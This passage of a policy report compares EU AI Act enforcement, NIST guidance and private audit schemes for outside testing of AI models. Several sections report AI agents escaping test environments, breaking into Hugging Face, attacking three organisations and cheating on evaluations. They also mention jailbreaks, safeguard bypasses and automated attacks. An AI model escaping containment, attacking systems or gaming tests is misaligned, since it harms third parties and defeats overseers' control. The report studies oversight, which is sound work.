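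The Code also provides for testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't hold up publication of findings for more than 30 business days. The Commission can arrange tests of its own under Article 92, so the EU's approach has three kinds of outside test:

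| Basis | Who chooses the tester | When | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Appendix 3.5 | The provider | Before release and after important changes | Adequate for the risk, with fewer safeguards where appropriate |
| Code, Measure 3.5 | The provider, under published criteria | After release | Free use of the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | When it needs to check compliance or investigate a risk | Whatever its decision specifies |

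### When a provider can do without outside testers

One of the two exceptions in Appendix 3.5 lets a provider skip the outside test if it establishes that its model is "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have been through the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

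The new model must then meet three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases. Finally, the provider must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

This exception makes sense for a developer's smaller, cheaper versions of a model it has already assessed, and a new flagship that beats its predecessor on every benchmark can't use it. The exception is harder to justify for a series of updates. The Code lets a provider disregard minor increases in capability, and it doesn't clearly prevent an exempted model from becoming the reference for the next one. Five small updates, each harmless compared with the one before, could add up to a model that is noticeably better at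 breaking into networks and that no outsider has tested for that ability. A reference model from before the Code may never have had an outside test at all.

The other exception applies when a provider can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It can then go ahead without one, but must count the missing test as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

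A search could easily fail for lack of time. A call of 20 business days and a test of 20 business days take eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate a contract or fix problems the test uncovers. A developer that starts looking a month before release will probably not find anyone, and the only word in the Code that discourages such a late start is "early". A good laboratory may also turn down work that comes with poor access or a restrictive contract.

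Evaluators are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, wrote that few organisations could conduct rigorous, secure and suitable assessments, and that testers' methods varied because technical standards were lacking. Its members benefit from the exception, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but a shortage is also to be expected in a field this new. The AI Office could narrow the exception by publishing a list of evaluators it considers qualified, and its work on scoring evaluators may lead to such a list.

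### What the AI Office sees

The provider applies both exceptions without prior approval. It must justify its choice in the Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. If the provider used outside evaluators, the report must explain why it chose them, what access they had, and whether their findings influenced the decision to release the model. The report must also contain the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. An official can therefore read what the model did during a few of the 50 break-ins and ask for more.

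The provider also gives the AI Office the evaluators' own reports, if they are available and confidentiality agreements allow it. The confidentiality condition could weaken the system, because the provider negotiates the agreement. A developer's summary might mention the laboratory's nine successes but leave out its remark that it ran out of time on the hardest networks. Alternatively, the provider can arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had, which would reveal such a complaint.

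The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases the Office lets a provider acting in good faith send a short interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The provider doesn't wait for approval in either case, so millions of people may already be using the model by the time an official decides that an outside test was too short. A notified body, by contrast, gives its verdict before the product is sold.

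Models released before August 2025 do not yet have to comply with the Act. Their providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year of providers' duties under the AI Act, the AI Office could only talk to them. It can now also compel them, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as the first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

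Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the possible fines.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission issues a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline. Access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the machines that run it. It can match or exceed the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators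 do.

These powers exceed those of a notified body and are a large part of the case for leaving the judgement to a regulator. A provider has less to gain from commissioning an easy test if it knows the Commission could repeat the 50 break-ins with a stronger version of the model.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, a standing list, direct appointment of Scientific Panel members, or procurement. When it checks their independence, it considers shared owners, managers and staff, and any contract with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. This includes contracts with other providers, so a laboratory that tests models for OpenAI under the Code may face questions if the Commission wants it to examine one of Google's. Past contracts don't automatically rule a laboratory out. The provider can object to an expert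 in writing, with reasons.

Where the Commission finds a problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach, and the implementing act mentions preventing a model's release as one purpose of these measures. They are the closest the system comes to a check before sale, but they depend on officials knowing about the problem in time.

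The Scientific Panel gives AI Office officials expertise they may not have in-house. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission appointed 60 independent experts for two-year terms, who advise on systemic risks, the classification of models and methods of evaluation. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is a member. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and his job includes support for model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Office's recent call for tenders for technical help with AI safety includes a part on testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

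### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within weeks of gaining the power. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and the legal news site Mondaq to 29 August. The later date can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. The other, on safety and security, covered independent external evaluation. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen has confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

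Nemko Digital, part of a certification group, adds that the Office asked what access providers had given external evaluators and what they had done about the evaluators' safety recommendations. The second question is more revealing. A provider can show with an invoice that it hired a laboratory, but to show that it acted on the findings it has to explain its decisions, and officials can compare that explanation with the laboratory's report.

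The requests are titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq treats them as binding on providers of general-purpose models and warns that a provider can be fined for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer. Providers of AI systems, it says, may decline to answer a simple request. A request does not mean that the Office has found any wrongdoing. Virkkunen told journalists in November that the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers.

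### OpenAI, Anthropic and the edge of the law

A series of incidents prompted the Office's later questions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The Office sent its requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising the Euronews report.

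On 6 November the Office sent further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves don't always know what their agents are doing. This is a serious difficulty for an approach that depends on evidence, because most of the evidence comes from the companies. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, The Future Society and other campaign groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations,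 including evaluation results. An outside test helps because someone other than the provider sees the model at work. But outside testers usually see the model for a few weeks in conditions that the provider has arranged, and they would probably have missed an escape that happened in another test.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that independent model evaluators are among the organisations that lost control of their agents. More outside testing therefore means more places from which a capable model with its safeguards off could escape. The Code requires evaluators to have suitable security, but the provider judges whether they do.

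The incidents also raised the question whether the AI Act applies to a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the escapes. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the Office won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The Code commits signatories to assess risks throughout development. If the lawyers are right, the Office would have most of its authority over a model only after release, and outside tests before release would depend more on the Code.

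### A regulator without a ruling

By December 2026 the Commission had not published a decision on whether any outside test was good enough. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

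The AI Office has made no decision in the four months since its powers took effect, but this is not a sign that the approach has failed, because a regulator that rushed its first case could lose it in court. In the meantime, a laboratory can't tell a client what kind of report will satisfy the Office, and a developer can't tell whether 20 business days with a good laboratory was enough. The Office may be giving clear answers in its compliance dialogues, but those are private, so only the companies taking part learn from them. Supporters of certification can fairly reply that a published standard, though slow to produce, would tell everyone at once what is required.

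Staff numbers also limit how many reports the Office can judge properly. Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts for it, subject to the 2027 budget. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, more than twice its size in July 2026. They had also assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The Office could realistically judge each case carefully for a dozen providers, but for hundreds of models it would have to raise the threshold, sample the reports, or rely on someone else's verdict. The last option would bring it close to certification.

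The planned proceedings may not settle what counts as an adequate outside test either. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's decision on this would depend on how the companies supervised their own experiments, and it could decide without ruling on any external evaluator's report.

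## The case for voluntary measurement guidance

Supporters of NIST's approach want it to work out how to measure AI systems well and to publish the methods. Developers can then run tests that others can check, and buyers can compare the results and set their own limits. NIST has no power to decide whether, for example, 12 unsafe replies in 1,000 is good enough, and supporters don't want it to make that decision.

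Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the political case for voluntary guidance at an awards ceremony in May 2025. He said people want to know whether someone has checked a model and whether it is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The better argument for voluntary guidance is that the science of AI testing is young. A 2% limit on unsafe replies means little if two laboratories disagree about which replies are unsafe. NIST can publish a draft, hear from people who have tried it and revise it while companies keep selling their products. Bad advice in a voluntary guide also does less damage than a bad rule because firms can ignore it, although they can ignore good advice too.

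### The AI Risk Management Framework

The best-known product of this approach is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), or AI RMF, which Congress called for in a 2020 law. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size and sector that design, sell or use AI. One of its four functions, Govern, applies to all of an organisation's AI work, while the other three can apply to one system at one stage of its life.

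| Function | What the organisation does | At the chatbot firm |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and responsibilities | Decides who can stop a release |
| Map | Works out how people will use a system and what could go wrong | Lists harms, such as giving out a customer's address |
| Measure | Chooses metrics and tests for those risks | Pays for the 1,000-prompt test |
| Manage | Ranks the risks and responds to them | Improves the filter and tests again |

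NIST's *Measure* advises organisations to start with their most significant risks and to document any risk that they will not or cannot measure. That would be useful in the chatbot's case, because a firm following this advice would record that nobody had tested whether the chatbot invents refund policies.

Measure 1.3, the item on outside testers, recommends that organisations involve internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers "and/or independent assessors" in regular assessments, so the chatbot firm can follow it by asking a colleague from another team to take part. The full text, reprinted in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-1.3*, also recommends consulting users and affected communities, but only as far as the organisation's own risk tolerance makes it necessary.

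In 2024 another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), took a firmer position. It accepted that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, but concluded in *Independent Evaluations* that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, partly because organisations may judge themselves less strictly than outsiders would.

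NIST doesn't audit organisations against the AI RMF or issue certificates for it, and its accreditation programme, NVLAP, covers only laboratories. A supplier that advertises itself as "AI RMF certified" is repeating a private company's opinion. An auditor would also struggle to fail anyone on an item like Measure 1.3, because it leaves so much for the organisation to decide. *AI Governance Playbook*, by the consultancy RockCyber, recommends ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to clients who want something certifiable.

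The framework is also under revision. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 NIST still described the new version on its website as in progress, and it will update the companion Playbook only after that version is finished. Meanwhile, NIST has kept adding to the framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* lists an April 2026 concept note for a profile, a version tailored to operators of critical infrastructure.

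The Action Plan's instruction doesn't concern outside assessors, so Measure 1.3 may well stay in the framework. The future of the advice on bias is harder to predict. Fairness, "with harmful bias managed", is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST will have to decide whether a passage about CV-screening software that wrongly rejects more women than men refers to diversity or describes a faulty product.

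### What NIST advises testers to do

The AI RMF is a guide for managers, and a laboratory needs more detail to run a good test. At the end of January 2026, the centre that is now CAISSI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. A benchmark, such as the 1,000 attack prompts, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the draft's advice, which covers a test from planning to reporting.

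Before testing, evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how someone will use the result. They should then say whether the benchmark measures that thing directly or is only a proxy for it. The 1,000 prompts directly measure how the chatbot handles those attacks, but they are a poor proxy for how it treats ordinary customers. A report that followed the draft would make that clear.

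The next step is to set the test conditions. A model that spends longer reasoning can score higher, so a comparison is fair only if the tester controls or reports the effort each model used. Internet access matters even more. An agent with a web connection might look up the answers, and its score would then show how well it searches. CAISI has published research on how agents cheat in evaluations.

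In the report, evaluators should give a confidence interval or standard error with every score and claim no more than the test supports. Suppose a firm's chatbot gives 12 unsafe replies to 1,000 prompts and a rival's gives 20. The firm would like to advertise that its product is 40% safer. But if each tester drew its prompts at random from the same large set, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates would run from about 1.9 percentage points in the firm's favour to 0.3 points in the rival's. Because that interval includes zero, the firm should say only that the test didn't settle which chatbot is safer.

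The draft also warns that benchmarks work best on structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less well where judgement or human interaction matters, as when testing whether a chatbot is rude to upset customers. Other NIST documents cover related problems, including AI 800-3 on statistical methods and a draft on measuring how much help a model gives a person, which CAISSI opened to comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

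Another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, is for organisations that want to build their own test. TEVV is NIST's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that starts from an organisation's objectives and ends with a custom assessment, the TEVV-Athlon. Like a decathlon, the assessment consists of several events. The events and the tools used with them produce blocks of data that correspond to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

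A chain of shops choosing a chatbot might care whether it resists attacks and gives correct information on refunds. The chain could test the first with the 1,000 prompts and the second by having staff pose as customers with awkward returns. It would learn far more about its own risks than it could from a general benchmark. But another chain would choose different events, so neither could use the other's results, and a firm selling to 40 chains might face 40 assessments. Supporters of European standards complain about this kind of duplication. NIST invited comments until 6 October 2026, including from the procurement specialists who would have to read such reports.

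Neither draft gives a commercial test any official standing. A laboratory that followed AI 800-2 in full would still produce reports with no official effect, but its clients could hold it to a public list of good practices.

### A testbed with hidden data

Developers train models on vast amounts of web material, which includes published test questions. A model can then score well because the answers were in its training data. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) to address this problem by running models on data their developers have not seen.

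Organisations can take part in AITE as data providers or model providers (NIST, 2026). A data provider, such as a genomics laboratory, submits an original dataset that others can't access, along with a useful task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models perform it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. The first tasks all involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE can't yet help the maker of a customer-service chatbot.

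A good AITE score is better evidence than a good score on a public benchmark, because the questions are secret and a developer can't easily train for them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions to judge their quality, so they have to trust NIST and the data provider. NIST sets no pass mark, and joining is voluntary.

### The government's own tests

CAISSI also tests models itself, with the agreement of the companies that build them. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISSI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies take part through a taskforce that CAISSI chairs, whose members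 include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of energy and homeland security.

Under these agreements, CAISI gets privileged access before and after release, and the two sides share results in confidence, according to a March 2026 overview (NIST, 2026). The developer also waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid testers to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards).

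CAISI has built an automated system that attacks AI agents using evolutionary search. It generates many attacks, keeps those that come closest to working and produces new variants of them. NIST concluded that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. The chatbot's 1.2% attack success rate came from a fixed list of prompts, so a patient attacker could probably succeed more often.

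This is government testing, which is easy to confuse with recognition of private tests. Public employees produce the result, and CAISI's agreements with developers don't commit any authority to rely on a private laboratory's report, such as the one on the 50 simulated break-ins.

CAISSI works with private evaluators. Its research agreements with METR (a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do), the company Scale AI, the research institute RAND and many others give it access to private benchmarks and data. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI. The questions are dual-use, meaning that the answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports accuracy of around 50% overall and 67% for the best models, which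 mostly answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use.

The government has gained another tool from Scale, but it hasn't accredited the company as a tester or attached any consequence to a DualChem score. Scale can truthfully advertise that it built the benchmark with CAISI, and some buyers will take that as an endorsement.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a second review process. The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' cyber capabilities and decide which are "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before its wider release. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating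 voluntary system for early government access* (2026) names NIST among the agencies with 60 days to act on the order.

Under Trump's AI cybersecurity order, the NSA runs the benchmarks. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the process "voluntary in form". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or approval before release. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), thought the reviews might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes that the administration reportedly finished the framework for developers in early August and declined to publish it.

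Classified benchmarks fit badly with the case for voluntary guidance, which depends on publishing methods so that others can use and criticise them. A commercial laboratory can't repeat a secret test, and a shop can't read the result. Hiding questions about how to break into computer networks is defensible, and AITE hides its data too, but keeping the rules for taking part secret is harder to justify.

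A dispute in the same month tested how far a developer could rely on government review. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested the model with the government beforehand and had received approval to release it. Three days after the release, Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos. The government believed that one of Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic replied that use of the bypass had revealed only minor security flaws, but it took both models offline for everyone.

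Lutnick's letter required a licence for any transfer to a foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that two weeks later, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners. Lawyers have questioned whether export law covers access to a model.

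If the account of the prior approval is right, the approval gave Anthropic very little protection. An EU company that follows a cited standard can make the authority show why its product fails. Anthropic had no equivalent right, because nobody had said in advance what effect a government test would have.

### Did CAISSI stop publishing?

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. The report, which appears in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, adds that officials had the centre take down its May announcement of the three new agreements. In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had started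 asking why.

The claim that CAISI has stopped publishing research is too broad, judging by NIST's own website. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported instruction. In October CAISI published advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and on 24 November it published the draft on uplift.

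The narrower claim, about assessments of particular models, has held up much better. On 24 November the July report was still the latest assessment on the page of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials may have allowed the report because the model was Chinese, since the Action Plan asks for published evaluations of Chinese models, but NIST hasn't explained the timing.

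The GLM-5.2 report shows what buyers lose when such reports stop. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and its cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Its safeguards gave mixed results, and people who run the model themselves can bypass them anyway. The report includes its methods and 95% intervals. It places models on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it about 91% of the time if it scored 400 points higher. CAISI gave no pass or fail verdict and left readers to decide how to use the comparison.

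### How voluntary guidance gains force

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration is governing AI mainly through procurement, security and infrastructure policy rather than a regulatory regime. Federal purchasing is the most direct route. Under a March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), CAISI helps the agency choose and interpret benchmarks and try out models in real government work. This supports USAi, a platform where agencies experiment with AI models. CAISI and GSA also plan guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt.

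FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a clause that the GSA has separately drafted for its AI contracts. The clause would give the government the right to evaluate a contractor's system for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. A company that refused would lose the contract.

As reported, the clause gives officials the right to run tests, and a private report would not replace those tests. A supplier might still pay a laboratory for a practice test. If one of the planned checklists ever included an independent test that followed AI 800-2, a commercial test report would have a defined official effect without a new law. There is also a political risk, because an official who decides what counts as ideological content has a lot of room to favour one supplier over another. The GSA did not answer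 FedScoop's questions about the scoring or whether it would publish results.

Private contracts work in much the same way. The chain of shops can write into its agreement that the chatbot firm must follow Measure 1.3 and use an outside assessor, which removes the "and/or", and can sue if the firm doesn't comply. Courts may give NIST's guidance some weight even without a contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that a NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company took enough care.

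State legislatures can go further and write the framework into a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it follows a named practice. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unsigned page on ai-era.pages.dev, lists Colorado, Texas and Virginia as states that have done so. Virginia probably doesn't belong on the list, because its governor vetoed the state's main AI bill in 2025. A company that claims this protection has to show that it followed the framework, and an independent test report would help. Where a statute refers to the latest version of the AI RMF, the revision that the White House ordered will change the state's rule without a vote in the legislature.

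### Money, authority and influence

The main criticism of CAISI is that it can't do the job its supporters describe. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, finds it short of money, authority and influence. It estimates that the centre has about $15 million for the year, from its $10 million budget and half of a two-year loan. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

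Transformer also compared the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models. Both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The comparison is suggestive, but CAISI shares its results with developers in confidence, so it may have found problems that developers did not publicly credit to it.

The complaint about money is the easiest to answer. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's budget to $20 million and write its role into law. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and Transformer itself credits the centre with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

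Supporters can reply that the testers' lack of authority is deliberate. Developers hand over unreleased models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and they might be much slower to do so if the testers could fine them. This is a fair defence of a measurement body, but it is less convincing once the government has begun to block releases, because developers then face regulatory consequences without published rules or a predictable procedure. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 does not close this gap, since the administration has not said how it will monitor what companies do under it.

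The complaint about influence has the most evidence. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before they went offline, yet Transformer found that CAISI's results had little effect on the decision, while the president's advisers and business leaders fought over it. The White House removed one director in April 2026, four days into the job. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report that cites The Information.

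A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, while others fear that officials will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. The centre might gain influence with the president but lose the trust of buyers, and voluntary guidance can't work without that trust because nobody has to follow it.

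Oduro (2025) raises a different objection in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, arguing that CAISSI's new mission concentrates on national security and the needs of industry and leaves out bias and discrimination. The mission statement supports her on the emphasis, since it directs the centre to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tests in those areas would not help a woman whom CV-screening software wrongly rejects. Other parts of NIST could address such cases, and a TEVV-Athlon could include a test for them, but only if an employer wanted one.

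A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI a different job. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. This would fully recognise private testers, but the two representatives had not introduced the bill by July 2026.

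## The case for private standards and registered auditors

Two states have already passed laws based on the same idea as Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, that private organisations should check AI while the government mostly decides who is fit to do it or which companies must pay for it. Supporters also want private bodies to write most of the standards. They include the non-profits Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for audits of the leading developers but doesn't carry them out. OpenAI and Anthropic backed California's AI safety bills, according to ByoViral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a news aggregator's summary.

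### Speed, competition and insurance

Private bodies can move faster than public ones. Most of the AI Act's harmonised standards are still drafts, while a private body can revise its standard every few months without needing a citation in an official journal. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, quotes its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, who argued that independent experts "can nimbly adapt to evolving technology".

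Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their economic version of the argument "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcome it wants, licenses several private regulators, and requires each company under the rules to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators choose their own methods and compete for customers. The government takes away the licence of any regulator whose customers fail to achieve the outcome.

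For customer-service chatbots, the target might be that no more than 2% of replies are unsafe. One private regulator might test with a fixed list of prompts, and another might pay people to attack the chatbot for a week. If the cheaper method worked just as well, firms would switch to it, and nobody would have to amend a law.

This works only if the government can measure the outcome itself. It could buy a sample of chatbots and count their unsafe replies. It can't do the same for a model that might help someone attack a power grid once in twenty years, because by the time the outcome is visible, it is too late for the licence to matter. The theory is therefore stronger for common, countable harms than for the rare disasters that most worry Anthropic and AVERI.

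Insurance can also make lenient testing expensive. In the 1890s, American insurers were paying for electrical fires, so they funded the laboratory that became UL, which wrote standards and tested products against them. Decades later, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration began accepting certificates from UL and similar laboratories, recognising a system that already worked.

Supporters of private assessors don't always want a limited role for government. In 2024 Anthropic argued that industry, government and academics should try out third-party testing before settling the standards. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the law to require tests by a qualified third party for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with failures blocking release. OpenAI's position is closer to the state laws. According to MultiState's *State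 AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, it has endorsed the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a de facto national standard. Large developers have an obvious interest in a single set of rules, though they may still be right to want one.

### Three private schemes

Private schemes already offer certificates or grades, so buyers don't have to wait for any of these laws. The schemes differ a great deal in what they examine.

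| Scheme | What it examines | Who decides | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certification firm that the organisation hires | A certificate for three years, with yearly checks |
| AILuminate | A chat system's replies to thousands of hazardous prompts | MLCommons' scoring software | A grade from Poor to Excellent |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | An auditor approved under the scheme | A certificate for one year, with quarterly tests, and a route to insurance |

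ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as an AI counterpart to ISO 9001. To be certified, the chatbot firm would have to decide which parts of its business to include, assess the risks to the firm and the effects on the public, and choose from a list of 38 controls, giving reasons for any it left out. The certifier reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision on certification. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certifiers must know.

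An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act and, like other management-system certificates, sets no limit on unsafe replies. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and in 2026 its Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. The auditors had examined how Anthropic manages AI and had not predicted what a model would do, so the attacks do not contradict the certificate.

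AILuminate is a benchmark, so there is no auditor to persuade. MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include Google and Microsoft, launched it in December 2024. Its official test uses 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 hazards, among them violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy, and a group of AI models judges the replies. A system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its replies break the rules. The other grades depend on a reference system made from two fairly small open-weight models:

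| Grade | Rate of rule-breaking replies |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

If the customer-service chatbot broke the rules in 1.2% of its replies on this test, it would get "Very Good" against a reference system with a 3% rate and "Good" against one with a 2% rate. A chain of shops could use the grades to compare two chatbots fairly, which it can't do when each firm's tester writes its own prompts. But "Good" only means about as safe as the reference system, and a shop manager who takes the word in its ordinary sense will expect more than that.

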